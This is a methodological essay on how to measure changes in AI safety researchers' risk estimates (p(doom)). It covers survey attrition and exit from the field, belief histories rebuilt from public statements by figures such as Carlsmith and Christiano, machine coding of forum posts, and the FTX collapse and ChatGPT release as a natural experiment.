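Recall is more useful for events that someone else may have recorded, such as the month a person started a fellowship or first attended a reading group. These dates can show how long the person had been hearing the arguments before taking a job, and where a record of an earlier estimate might survive. People are much less reliable at dating a change of opinion. Among Americans who said in 1972 that they had changed party allegiance at some point in their lives, 91% contradicted themselves within four years about whether they had changed, when, or from what.

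Documents from the time avoid the problem, because the researcher can read the old opinion instead of asking people to recall it. A fellowship application, an email to a friend or a dated public statement may contain a probability. Even a sentence such as "I'm not convinced this is a real risk" is better evidence of what its writer believed that year than a precise percentage they recall ten years later.

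## Leaving the survey and leaving the field

However accurately a survey team records people's beliefs, it needs a later answer to see whether they have changed, and some people never give one. Survey researchers call this attrition. It is a bigger problem for a panel of AI safety researchers than for most panels, because the study also has to measure who leaves the field, and the survey team can't easily tell whether someone who doesn't reply has left or is busy.

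Imagine that 100 people in the field answered a first survey, and that three years later they divide as follows:

| | Would answer a second survey | Would not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the field | 60 | 15 |
| Left the field | 10 | 15 |

If the second survey goes out through the field's mailing lists, 60 people reply. Another 15 members see it and ignore it. Ten former members would have answered but never receive it, because they have unsubscribed or lost their work email address. The remaining 15 have also left and wouldn't have answered even if they had received it. The researcher can't tell from the data which of the 40 people who didn't reply have left, and so can't calculate the exit term. Assuming that all 40 have left would put the departure rate at 40%, when the true figure is 25%.

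Anyone with an internet connection can often find out where a person now works. Only that person can report what they now believe.

### Where fellowship alumni go

In 2024 MATS surveyed the roughly 157 people who had completed its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those 72, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and another 29% did alignment research independently, a total of 78%, or about 56 people. The share of all alumni still in the field was between 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left, and 90%, if they had all stayed.

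Some late replies hint that the alumni who didn't respond differed from those who did. Only one of the 72 alumni in the main results worked on making AI more capable. Two more who did such work first answered in September 2024, too late to be included. Several others also answered late, so these two can't be used to estimate a rate, but they suggest that a survey can miss people who have moved into other work if it closes too early.

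MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies, mostly from engaged and successful alumni. MATS's *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses 106 of them, and its figures conflict. The table implies that about 95% worked at AI safety organisations, but the commentary gives 50–80% or more. The table also has about 81% at leading AI companies, so at least three quarters of respondents would have to be in both groups. The analysis treats blank answers as "no", so it counts someone who skipped the funding question as having received no funding.

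Public profiles can show where people work even if they don't answer surveys. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay gathered 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships. He found that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, while around 30 people (4.5%) were at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. Clay calls the 80% figure rough because he used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety. His sample also includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has lost faith in the field might remove the fellowship from their profile, or keep it because it was hard to get into.

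MATS likewise said in its call for applications for summer 2026 that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. A third of Clay's profiles come from MATS, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples didn't overlap.

Career records like Clay's don't include p(doom), but a test for selective exit could use them to identify who left the field. If a fellowship had asked for p(doom) on its application form, a researcher could check years later whether fellows who gave low estimates were more likely to have left, without a follow-up survey.

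This test would need fewer people if researchers followed them for longer. If 5% of the more worried fellows left each year, compared with 10% of the less worried, a researcher would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference after one year. After five years, 23% of the more worried group and 41% of the less worried would have left, and about 100 people in each would be enough. For comparison, MATS says it has had 446 fellows. Even with the longer follow-up, the test would miss anyone who changed their mind before leaving.

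### How many people leave effective altruism

Effective altruists have been trying for longer to count who leaves, and their estimates depend heavily on how they treat people who stop responding. The pledge organisation Giving What We Can counted these people separately from those who left. Wildeford reports that, in 2014, 1.7% of its members were leaving each year and another 4.7% were going silent, meaning that the organisation had not heard from them for two years. At those rates, 92% of members would remain after five years if the silent ones were all still giving, and 72% if they had all left.

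The Effective Altruism Survey gives an even wider range of retention estimates. Matching respondents by email found only 16% of people after two years, so Wildeford also made an estimate without matching. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, and 885 respondents to the 2018 survey said they had joined the movement by 2014, which suggests that about 60% were still involved. This could be too high, because some of the 885 may not have taken the 2014 survey.

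Other estimates rely on personal knowledge. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) listed 38 people he had met in his first year in the effective altruism movement and judged how committed each was about five years later. He sorted them into two groups by how large a part the movement played in their lives, using donations of 50% or 10% of income as a rough guide. Nine of the 16 people in the 50% group and eight of the 22 in the 10% group had stayed at about the same level. He suspected the true losses were greater, since he tends to drift apart from people who leave.

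Most people who drifted from the more committed group reduced their commitment without dropping out. When asked, Savoie estimated that about three quarters of them had moved down to the 10% level. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on ‘value drift’*, calculates that only about two of the 16 had dropped out completely.

Savoie did not count a change of cause as drift. If someone switched their donations from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to a malaria charity and gave the same amount, he recorded no change. A person could stop worrying about AI entirely and still count as retained, so even a perfect retention rate for effective altruism would be little evidence of who leaves AI safety.

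Todd's own estimate came from the guest list of a retreat in 2014. He and his colleagues went through the 69 names and counted about ten who had dropped out within six years. None of the 14 staff had clearly left, and only one of the 24 speakers had. Todd expects people with friends and colleagues in the movement to be the least likely to leave. He estimates that about 10% of highly engaged people with such ties drop out or become less involved over five years, compared with 40% of those who have taken the giving pledge but do little else.

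People who are less engaged also tend to be less concerned about the long-run future, so when they leave, the remaining group should look more concerned. The effect may be small, though. In the 2020 survey, 58% of the more engaged and 38% of the least engaged favoured longtermist causes. If a movement with those rates began with equal numbers of each group and lost 10% of the more engaged and 40% of the least engaged, the share favouring longtermist causes would rise only from 48% to 50%. Exit could explain a large rise in concern only if people left because of their beliefs, or because of something much more closely tied to those beliefs than engagement is.

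In *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* (2021), the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and online forum, checked whether people missing from a survey were still involved in the movement. It started with 129 people who had attended an online conference and said they worked for an effective altruist organisation. Only 29% could be matched to a response to the 2020 Effective Altruism Survey. Adding records of events, forum visits, donations and online courses raised the share with some sign of continued involvement to 70%.

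A member of staff then looked up the other 39 by hand:

| What had happened | People |
|---|---|
| Still listed in the same job | 16 |
| Known personally to be still involved | 8 |
| New job in the movement | 5 |
| Had never been an employee | 3 |
| No information found | 1 |
| Appeared to have really left | 6 |

Only 6 of the 39 silent people had left, or 4.7% of the original 129. That is very close to Todd's estimate for people at this level of engagement, but with so few leavers the true rate could easily be between 2% and 10%. CEA calculated that it would need 185 people to detect a fall in annual retention from 95% to 90%.

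Looking people up can also give the wrong answer. A commenter on Savoie's article searched for 17 people from CEA's 2011 team and found nothing current about four of them. One of the four later returned to work at CEA. Another member of the 2011 team, whom the commenter had listed in a senior role, had stopped really identifying with effective altruism.

### When weighting works

Survey researchers usually correct for attrition by giving extra weight to remaining respondents who resemble those who stopped answering. ELSOC, a panel survey of Chilean adults, has lost men faster than women. According to ELSOC's *Survey Attrition*, the original sample had 1,163 men and 1,764 women in 2016, and 631 of the men and 1,108 of the women took part in 2021. Counting each remaining man as 1.84 people and each remaining woman as 1.59 restores the original balance of men and women.

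The same method could work for the imaginary panel of 100. Suppose half of its members were employees when they first answered and half were students. At the second survey, the 40 employees who answer have raised their estimates by an average of 6.5 points, and the 20 students who answer have raised theirs by an average of 2. The average rise among all 60 is 5 points, but employees are overrepresented. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers the average to 4.25 points.

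Weighting gives the right answer if the students who didn't reply changed their estimates by as much as the students who did, and likewise for the employees. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Under it, whether people reply can depend on anything the researcher has recorded, including their first p(doom), but not on anything else related to how their estimate changed. For example, Rethink Priorities found some evidence that people who first heard of effective altruism in different ways stop answering its survey at different rates. Since the survey records how people heard of the movement, weighting can correct for that.

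Weighting can't correct for people who stop answering because their beliefs changed. Suppose the 30 silent students stopped answering because they no longer found AI frightening, and their estimates fell by an average of 10 points. If the silent employees changed like the other employees, the true average change among all 100 people would be a rise of only 0.65 points. Weighting would still give 4.25 points, and researchers couldn't detect the mistake from either survey, because these students formed their new view after the first survey and never took the second.

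### Putting bounds on the silent 40

A researcher who doesn't want to guess how the silent members changed can instead calculate what the average would be if they had changed as much as seems possible in each direction. The 60 who replied rose by 5 points on average. If the other 40 changed by anything from −20 to +10 points on average, then the true change lies between

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−20) = −5 points

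and

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = +7 points.

The group as a whole may therefore have become less worried, even though the people who answered became more worried. The average change across the group would be zero if the estimates of those who didn't answer had fallen by 7.5 points on average.

These bounds require no assumption about why people stopped answering, but they depend on the limits of −20 and +10. If the members who stopped answering started at an average of 25%, arithmetic alone limits their average change to between −25 and +75 points, which widens the range to between −7 and +33. Anyone using narrower limits should choose them before seeing the results and explain the choice.

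The width of the range is the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the distance between the limits. Here that is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. Surveying 10,000 people would leave the width at 12 points if 40% of them still didn't answer, while reducing the share who didn't answer to 10% would cut it to 3.

### Adding new people to the panel

Researchers can also add new respondents, called a refreshment sample, at a later wave. ELSOC added 1,519 people in 2018, when its original sample had shrunk from 2,927 to 2,229.

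Suppose that in the imaginary panel, the 60 people who later answered and the 40 who didn't both started at an average of 25%. The 60 who answered now average 30%. The researcher recruits a refreshment sample from the same original population and finds an average of 26%. If the new sample is representative, the whole group has risen by only one point, so the 40 who didn't answer must have fallen to an average of 20%.

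*Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (2001), by Keisuke Hirano, Guido Imbens, Geert Ridder and Donald Rubin, shows that researchers can also use a refreshment sample to test assumptions about why people stop responding. With only the original panel, they can't rule out either the assumption that nonresponse depends on people's first answers or the assumption that it depends on their current ones. With a refreshment sample they can, because the two assumptions usually imply different current answers for the population as a whole.

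The new data also make it possible to fit a model in which a person's first and current answers both affect their chance of replying, as long as the two effects add together. Current sceptics could be less likely to reply than people who are worried, for example. The model would fail if sceptics who used to be worried stopped replying, perhaps because they were embarrassed about changing their minds, while lifelong sceptics were still happy to answer.

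Finding the right people to add is the hard part for AI safety. A fresh sample of today's field would leave out everyone who has left and include newcomers who weren't in the original population. The researcher would need to list people who were in the field at the time of the first survey and invite some who had not taken part, wherever they work now. Old staff pages and lists of fellows could provide the names.

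The refreshment sample would need many respondents. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 24 points, as they did among the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026, the average from 100 new respondents has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. That gives a range only slightly narrower than −5 to +7. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 550 respondents. And if former members who have become sceptical ignore this invitation too, the refreshment sample will have the same bias as the panel it was supposed to correct.

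### Asking the people who left

Finding the people who stopped answering would probably be a better use of the money. Todd suggested something similar for measuring retention in effective altruism. His ideal study would choose its sample in advance, record whatever might predict dropping out, and try hard to reach everyone after five years.

The researcher can follow up with only a sample of the people who didn't respond. Suppose they choose 20 of the silent 40 at random, look up where each works, and write to them personally, offering $200 each for a short interview, or at most $4,000 in total. Say 15 accept, and their estimates have fallen by an average of 2 points. If the researcher keeps the same limits for the quarter of the 40 who still can't be reached, the average change among all 100 lies between +0.4 and +3.4 points. Chance adds about two points of uncertainty at each end because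 15 people represent 30, but the range is still much narrower than before.

Programmes and employers could make it easier to follow people who leave the field by collecting a personal email address from everyone who joins and asking permission to use it after they leave. An outside interviewer could ask for p(doom) in the week someone leaves, using the same wording as in earlier surveys, and again a year later. The first answer would help show whether the person changed their mind before leaving, and the second would show whether their estimate changed once they no longer had worried colleagues around them.

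The interviews should also ask why people left, because leaving is weak evidence about what someone believes. For *Retention in EA*, West (2021) asked about 20 people who knew the effective altruism movement well why highly engaged members drop out. Eleven said that people can't find a way to contribute, seven mentioned major life events, and five mentioned burnout or mental health. Nine mentioned cultural fit, personal conflict or disagreement over causes, but only one of the nine mentioned disagreement over causes. However, the interviewees were explaining why other people leave, and someone who has stopped believing in a cause might tell colleagues that they are tired.

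Interviews with members gave similar results. For *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 people, and those who reported that their values had shifted often mentioned losing touch with the community, competing values or burnout. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Someone in that position could leave the field with their p(doom) unchanged. Others leave for better pay, and a fellow who joins an AI company's product team may still think that AI is likely to kill everyone.

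Despair can even make selective exit lower the field's average estimate instead of raising it. Suppose the people who stay in the field average 30%. Ten colleagues leave because they have come to think the risk is only 5%, and ten others leave because they put it at 80% and no longer believe their work can help. The 20 leavers average 42.5%, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the field loses its most worried members. Only the individual answers would show that half of the leavers left because they had stopped worrying.

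## Belief histories rebuilt from public statements

Researchers can follow some people without surveying them, because those people have stated their p(doom) in public more than once. They collect a person's dated statements from papers, blog posts, interviews and forecasting sites, record what each number refers to, and compare the numbers given for the same question. The statements usually stay online even after the person has left the field.

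The hard part is deciding which estimates are of the same probability. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 10%. That year he also gave a 20% chance of humanity dying out or losing control of its future if something more intelligent than humans appears this century. The second number is higher because it assumes that such a thing appears, not because Ord had become twice as worried. The two numbers agree if he thought it had about a 50% chance of appearing. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write the second kind of number as p(doom|TAI), the probability of doom given transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people.

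### Existing collections

The largest collection, about 1,300 public predictions gathered by AI Impacts (2015), is the least useful here. The predictions are about when human-level AI will arrive, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. A single informal online poll supplied 888 of them, and only 65 are individual statements made outside surveys. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, when one person had made several of these statements less than ten years apart, the team removed the repeats. This stops people who predict often from being counted several times, but it also removes the pairs that would show a change of mind. The deleted entries are still on the last sheet of the team's spreadsheet, so a researcher could restore them.

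Michael Aird, then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, announced a collection that covers catastrophe in *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020). Aird gave each estimate a row with the person's name, the year, the event and the source. When someone later revised a number, the revision could end up in the notes column, where a reader sorting the numbers would miss it. He last updated the database in May 2023.

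AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table last modified in December 2023, lists 25 estimates from 15 people and marks each person's most recent one. Five of the 15 have estimates from more than one year, but only Joseph Carlsmith answered the same question both times.

The simplest collection is the campaign group PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, which gives one current number per person. It often omits the deadlines for these estimates, and it leaves out most earlier values. A later version of the list also dropped a note explaining that the number from Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, refers specifically to AI takeover. Archived copies of the page could supply old values, but they would show when PauseAI edited the list, not when each person gave their estimate.

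### Turning a statement into data

A coder, who turns statements into data, has to record the event, the deadline and any condition, such as "if nobody works on safety". The coder also has to record whether the number is a best guess or a limit. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%. That is a lower limit, and his best guess could have been 10% or 40%. If he had later published a best guess of 30%, a careless coder would have recorded a threefold rise.

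Some statements contain no number. The physicist Frank Tipler told an interviewer that he now thought humans would be wiped out this century. Aird added the quotation to his database but left the estimate blank. Tipler may have meant any probability above 50%, or only that people should pay more attention to the danger.

Two reasonable coding rules can give quite different results. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala recorded the year by which each speaker thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which the speaker had implied that its arrival was more likely than not. Under AI Impacts' rule, someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as 3000, although they probably expect it much sooner. On the same cleaned-up set of statements, the median was 2030 under Armstrong and Sotala's rule and 2037 under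 AI Impacts' rule. If a coder had used one rule for old statements and the other for new ones, the predictions would have seemed to shift by seven years.

### Joseph Carlsmith and Rohin Shah

Carlsmith's history is the cleanest. In 2021, in a report for Open Philanthropy, he estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. He multiplied six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

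0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

The steps are that people can build AI capable of planning and strategy; that they have strong incentives to do so; that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; that some unsafe versions seek power in very damaging ways; that this permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and that the result counts as an existential catastrophe. In 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. The event and deadline were the same, so the increase reflects a change in his stated view rather than in the question.

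The new total doesn't show which steps he reconsidered. Raising the third from 40% to 80% would double the product, as would raising the third and fifth to about 57% each. The change was also not large compared with the range he gave in 2021, when he said his estimate could reasonably lie anywhere from 0.1% to 40%. Nate Soares used the same six steps that year and arrived at 77%.

Shah, an AI safety researcher, has given more numbers than Carlsmith, but fewer of them are comparable. These come from AI Impacts' table and Aird's database:

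| Year | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10% | AI going badly without extra safety work by longtermists |
| 2020 | about 5% | Existential catastrophe from AI working against humans |
| Later in 2020 | about 9% | Apparently the same, after he grew more worried about sudden jumps in AI progress |
| 2021 | 33–70% | Extinction if literally nobody tries to address the problems |

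Only Shah's move from 5% to 9% looks like a change of mind. The last number rests on an assumption that he knew to be false, since he was working on the problems himself, so plotting it with the others would misleadingly suggest that he became much more worried in 2021. AI Impacts gives 5% as his most recent overall estimate and leaves out the 9%, which appears only in Aird's notes.

Shah also said that the 5% was his opinion before he took other people's views into account. Suppose instead that a researcher's own reasoning gives 5%, but she publishes the average of that and her colleagues' typical estimate. If she moves from an office where people say 5% to one where they say 25%, her published number rises from 5% to 15% without her hearing any new arguments. A coder measuring socialisation can't tell this change from persuasion without recording whether her number includes other people's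 views.

Two other people in AI Impacts' table seem to have changed their estimates a lot, in opposite directions, but each gave estimates for two different outcomes, so neither has necessarily changed their mind. Katja Grace gave 7% in 2022 for AI destroying the world, and 19% in 2023 for a bad future in which AI agents with bad goals control most thinking work. Buck Shlegeris gave 50% in 2020 for any existential catastrophe from AI, and 25% in 2023 for only an AI coup.

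### Paul Christiano

Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, said in 2019 that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation. That figure measures expected loss of value rather than the probability of catastrophe, so a 20% chance of losing half of the future's value would also come to 10%. He added that he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again. Even this early estimate came after he entered the field, since he had gone to work on alignment at OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017 (Filan 2021).

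In 2023 he published a much more careful breakdown. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, an 11% chance that most humans die because of one, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, 9% for extinction from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other permanent mistakes. Any of the three could pass for his p(doom). Replying to a reader, he also put the chance of takeover at around 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. (AI Impacts' table, edited later that year, still gives the 10% from 2019 as his latest estimate.)

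In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and that he hoped governments would slow development. A few days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. In the same interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

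The coin flip is more than double his p(doom) of 22% from 2023, but he gave the two estimates under different conditions. The 22% included the effect of people's efforts to prevent a takeover, whereas the coin flip was for development at full speed. Its closest counterpart from 2023 may be his 50% for a world that makes no such effort, though the match is imperfect because companies can race and still do some safety work.

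Christiano clearly expects the danger sooner than he used to. An earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, gives his 2023 estimates for the arrival of very powerful AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If that AI had a 22% chance of taking over once it arrived, the risk of takeover by 2030 was about 3%. With the same 22%, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year makes the risk for that year alone about 7%. Earlier arrival could therefore explain most of a one-year risk near 10%, even if he thinks AI is hardly more dangerous than he thought it was in 2023. This calculation is rough because it treats the AI he had in mind in 2023 as equivalent to superintelligence and assumes that any takeover follows within the year.

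News seems the most likely cause. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that the board member pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Anyone could have read about those results. He had also been in the field for at least nine years by then, so a socialisation effect would probably have appeared earlier.

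### Daniel Kokotajlo and Geoffrey Hinton

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Rodriguez, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says his median date for superintelligence was 2027 when the scenario came out and had since moved to 2029. He changed it partly because of a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which suggested that AI assistants might slow experienced programmers down. News can therefore lead even someone well known for worrying about AI to expect the danger later.

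However, Kokotajlo could expect superintelligence two years later than he did before and still think it just as likely to kill everyone. The delay would lower his p(doom) only if the question had a near deadline, or if he thought people would use the extra time well. Rodriguez's summary is also second-hand, and a proper history would use Kokotajlo's own dated forecasts.

Hinton would be a more valuable case, because he spent most of his career developing neural networks rather than working on safety. An early estimate from him might predate his becoming a public voice on AI risk. PauseAI notes that he recently said "Kinda 50-50" and earlier mentioned 10%, but gives no date for either. The 50-50 was about good outcomes for humanity, and an outcome that isn't good isn't necessarily extinction. The apparent fivefold rise is not usable data until someone finds both original statements and checks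 what he was asked.

Christiano, Carlsmith, Shah and Kokotajlo had all started working on AI risk before they gave the first estimate listed here. Their histories can show changes of mind after they entered the field, but provide almost no evidence of what any of them believed before then.

### Who publishes a number, and when

Most people in AI safety have never published a p(doom). Those who have are mostly prominent, and they don't speak at random times. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 20 have raised their estimate by ten points, 20 have lowered it by ten and 60 haven't changed it. The average change is zero. If half of those who became more worried say so in public, but only a tenth of everyone else does, the published record will contain ten rises, two falls and six unchanged estimates, for an average rise of 4.4 points. Someone who republishes a forecast on a fixed schedule avoids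 this problem, because they also report when their estimate hasn't changed.

Reporters can also alter a speaker's claim, so coders should work from transcripts. Constantin's headline gives Christiano's one-year risk as about 10%, but his words, "more like 10% than 1%", could also come from someone who thinks 5%. According to Wells's subtitle, AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano made a weaker claim when he told the audience that an AI accident is the most likely reason that most people in the room will die, since the most likely of many causes can still have a probability below half.

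It is unclear which way all this biases the numbers. The question came up in 2021, when Rob Bensinger published his survey of AI safety researchers. Aird noticed that its results were roughly the fourth highest of about 15 estimates he knew of, even though many of the others came from people at the same organisations. He wondered whether optimists were more likely to have published an estimate.

Bensinger thought optimists about AI risk were more likely than pessimists to share their views publicly. Someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. Pessimists may also fear causing a panic, or may not want to spend weeks defending an unusual view. People who think the world handles problems well may be optimistic both about AI and about discussing it openly. With so few public estimates, chance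 also plays a part, because if the first person to speak happens to be an optimist, other optimists may find it easier to follow.

Aird replied that if people give lower numbers in public than they believe, anonymous surveys should produce higher ones. Yet three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced lower numbers than Bensinger's. Another participant answered that one of them dated from 2008 and another had asked AI researchers in general, which left only the 2020 survey by Clarke and his colleagues as a fair comparison. The same participant admitted he had twice caught himself giving lower numbers than usual for how soon transformative AI would arrive, because he thought high numbers would put off the people he was talking to.

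Public predictions of when AI will arrive seem biased towards early dates. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the statements put human-level AI roughly a decade earlier. The team had expected something like this, because people with exciting things to say are keener to say them. Public statements could both favour early dates and understate the risk, since predicting thinking machines within 20 years may make a speaker interesting, while predicting everyone's death may put an audience off.

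The pressure to give low numbers in public may also have eased over time. A researcher who privately put the risk at 40% throughout might have said 20% in 2021, when a high number sounded eccentric, and 40% in 2026, when Christiano could talk about even odds on a convention-centre stage. Her public estimate would have doubled even though her private estimate hadn't changed.

Published estimates also influence each other. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates. In his announcement of the database, he says that estimates from an informal 2008 survey probably contributed to his own decision to change career. If so, at least some of the field's influence on him came before he joined it.

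### Reading forum archives by machine

Public forums could fill the largest gap in these histories. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum hold years of dated posts and comments by people who were not prominent, some of whom later took jobs in AI safety. A student's comment from 2018 may contain a risk estimate that nobody asked for at the time. There is too much for people to read, but a language model could search the text for probabilities and fill in the same fields as a human coder.

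No published study seems to have used public statements to trace how people's p(doom) changed over time. The closest thing is a search tool that a member of the effective altruism forum built for 392 podcast episodes, including *AXRP* and Patel's show. It searches by meaning and finds, for example, the AI safety communicator Robert Miles putting his p(doom) at 90–99%. Someone still has to work out what each number refers to and whether the speaker gave an earlier one.

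The discussion under Christiano's 2023 breakdown would be a good test for a program that extracts estimates from public statements. His post gives ten different percentages, three of which only illustrate how much his answer varies from day to day. In the replies, he adds conditional estimates, another researcher gives his own estimates of 24% for takeover and 31% for doom, and a third person puts the chance of disaster at 95% or more if governance fails. A program that took the first percentage near the word "doom" could easily attribute one person's estimate to another. Human readers get confused too. One commenter had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than 50%, and learned from the post that it depended on which question he was answering.

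Even small error rates can badly distort measures of change. If a model codes 90% of statements correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will code both a person's earlier and later statements correctly only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Among 1,000 people, about 190 pairs of statements would contain a mistake, so if 100 people really changed their minds, false changes could outnumber real ones.

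To check the model, two people should independently code a random sample of several hundred passages without seeing its answers. Agreement between them sets a realistic target, but they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the model and a human reader agree on the event in 85% of passages and would have agreed on half by chance, kappa is 0.7. The researchers should calculate kappa separately for the event, the deadline and the condition, because a model may copy percentages perfectly and still miss every condition attached to them. They should also read a sample of the passages the model skipped, since statements without a percentage sign are easy to overlook. They should check the passages behind every apparent change of mind themselves before counting it.

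Researchers could resolve some ambiguities by asking people about their past statements. People's memories of their old estimates are unreliable, but a researcher can show them their own comment and ask whether "doom" included a bad future in which humans survive. If someone also answered a survey at about the same time and agrees to have the two linked, the difference between the answers would show how much that person adjusts their estimate in public.

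Even if researchers code every public statement correctly, they can't tell why someone stopped making them. Someone who gives an estimate of 30% in 2020 and never mentions the subject again may still think 30%, may have stopped worrying, or may have joined a company that discourages its staff from posting.

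## November 2022 as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an outside event that affects some people and not others. It can come close to an experiment that researchers can't run, such as cutting off funding for a random half of the field or showing a startling new AI system to a random half of the world. November 2022 produced two candidates. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were major funders of AI safety and effective altruism, went bankrupt on 11 November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

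The collapse of FTX should mainly have changed who was in the field. Some people lost their grants, others no longer wanted to be associated with the field, and potential recruits had a reason to stay away. It gave people little reason to change their p(doom), because the failure of an exchange is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. ChatGPT should mainly have changed beliefs, including those of outsiders, because anyone could try it.

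However, ChatGPT also gave newly worried people a reason to join the field, and FTX may have made some members doubt the leaders whose arguments had persuaded them. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that 31% of the effective altruists who answered had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leadership, while 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy.

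### Two shocks that push the same way

Suppose effective altruists' average concern about AI rose by six points between early 2022 and late 2023. ChatGPT may have changed members' minds, and the collapse of FTX may have changed who was a member. A before-and-after comparison measures only the sum of these two effects. ChatGPT may have caused the whole rise, or FTX may have, or ChatGPT may have raised the average by eight points while FTX lowered it by two.

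The evidence suggests that FTX drove out people who were less worried about AI. That would make f positive, and the shocks harder to tell apart than if f were negative. In the FTX survey, respondents who favoured longtermist causes, including AI, were less troubled by the crisis than those who favoured causes such as global poverty. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* also found that people who leaned towards longtermist causes were more satisfied with the movement (a correlation of 0.25) and more likely to expect to stay for three more years (0.29). If people acted on those expectations, the movement would have become more concerned about AI even without ChatGPT.

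However, a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation, and people who expect to stay may still leave. In the 2024 survey, how highly people rated AI was only weakly related to whether they expected to stay.

The movement's online forum shows how the two shocks can look like one trend. According to *EA EDA Looking at Forum Trends across 2023* (2024), AI safety became the forum's biggest topic in 2023, while overall engagement fell. If a forum has 1,000 posts a month, 200 of them about AI, and loses half of the other 800, AI's share rises from 20% to 33% without any increase in posts about AI.

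### A survey that was open on both dates

The 2022 Effective Altruism Survey was collecting answers when both shocks arrived. Moss and Sleegers (2022), in *Announcing EA Survey 2022*, opened it on 31 October and planned to close it on 1 December, then extended the deadline to the end of the year. Its 3,567 respondents therefore fall into three periods:

| When people answered | What had happened |
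|---|---|
| From 31 October to early November | Neither shock |
| From mid-November to 29 November | FTX had collapsed |
| From 30 November to 1 January | FTX had collapsed and ChatGPT was out |

When an event interrupts a survey, political scientists can compare people who answered before it with people who answered after it, as if the date had divided the sample at random. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández reviewed more than 40 such studies in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* and applied the method to the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, which happened during a European survey.

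Comparing people interviewed before and after an event relies on two main assumptions. The first is that nothing else that affects the answers changes at the same time as the event. The 2016 attack in Nice, for example, took place on Bastille Day, so a change in French political attitudes could have come from the attack or from the national holiday. The second is that early and late respondents are alike, apart from the event's effect on them. But in 18 of the 21 countries in the European survey, people who took more attempts to reach tended to be interviewed later.

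Rethink Priorities used response dates to study satisfaction with the movement, which fell after the FTX news broke. Because highly engaged people tend to answer early, the team checked each level of engagement separately and found a fall in all of them. In the comments on *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, a reader thought satisfaction had already been slipping before the collapse. An analyst replied that answers from before 9 November showed no such trend. He was more worried about differences between early and late respondents, such as engagement, and added that the crisis might have prompted unhappy people to take the survey.

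People remembered their satisfaction at the start of November as 0.54 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than their current satisfaction. Average satisfaction was 7.26 in the 2020 survey and 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse in 2022. After the team adjusted for differences in engagement, satisfaction was slightly above its 2020 level before the collapse and below it afterwards.

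No one seems to have published the same comparison for AI's priority rating, although respondents also rated AI in that survey. The middle period is especially useful because it contains the FTX collapse but not ChatGPT's release. If AI's rating rose between early and late November, FTX would be a more likely cause than ChatGPT, whereas a rise between late November and December would suggest ChatGPT as the cause.

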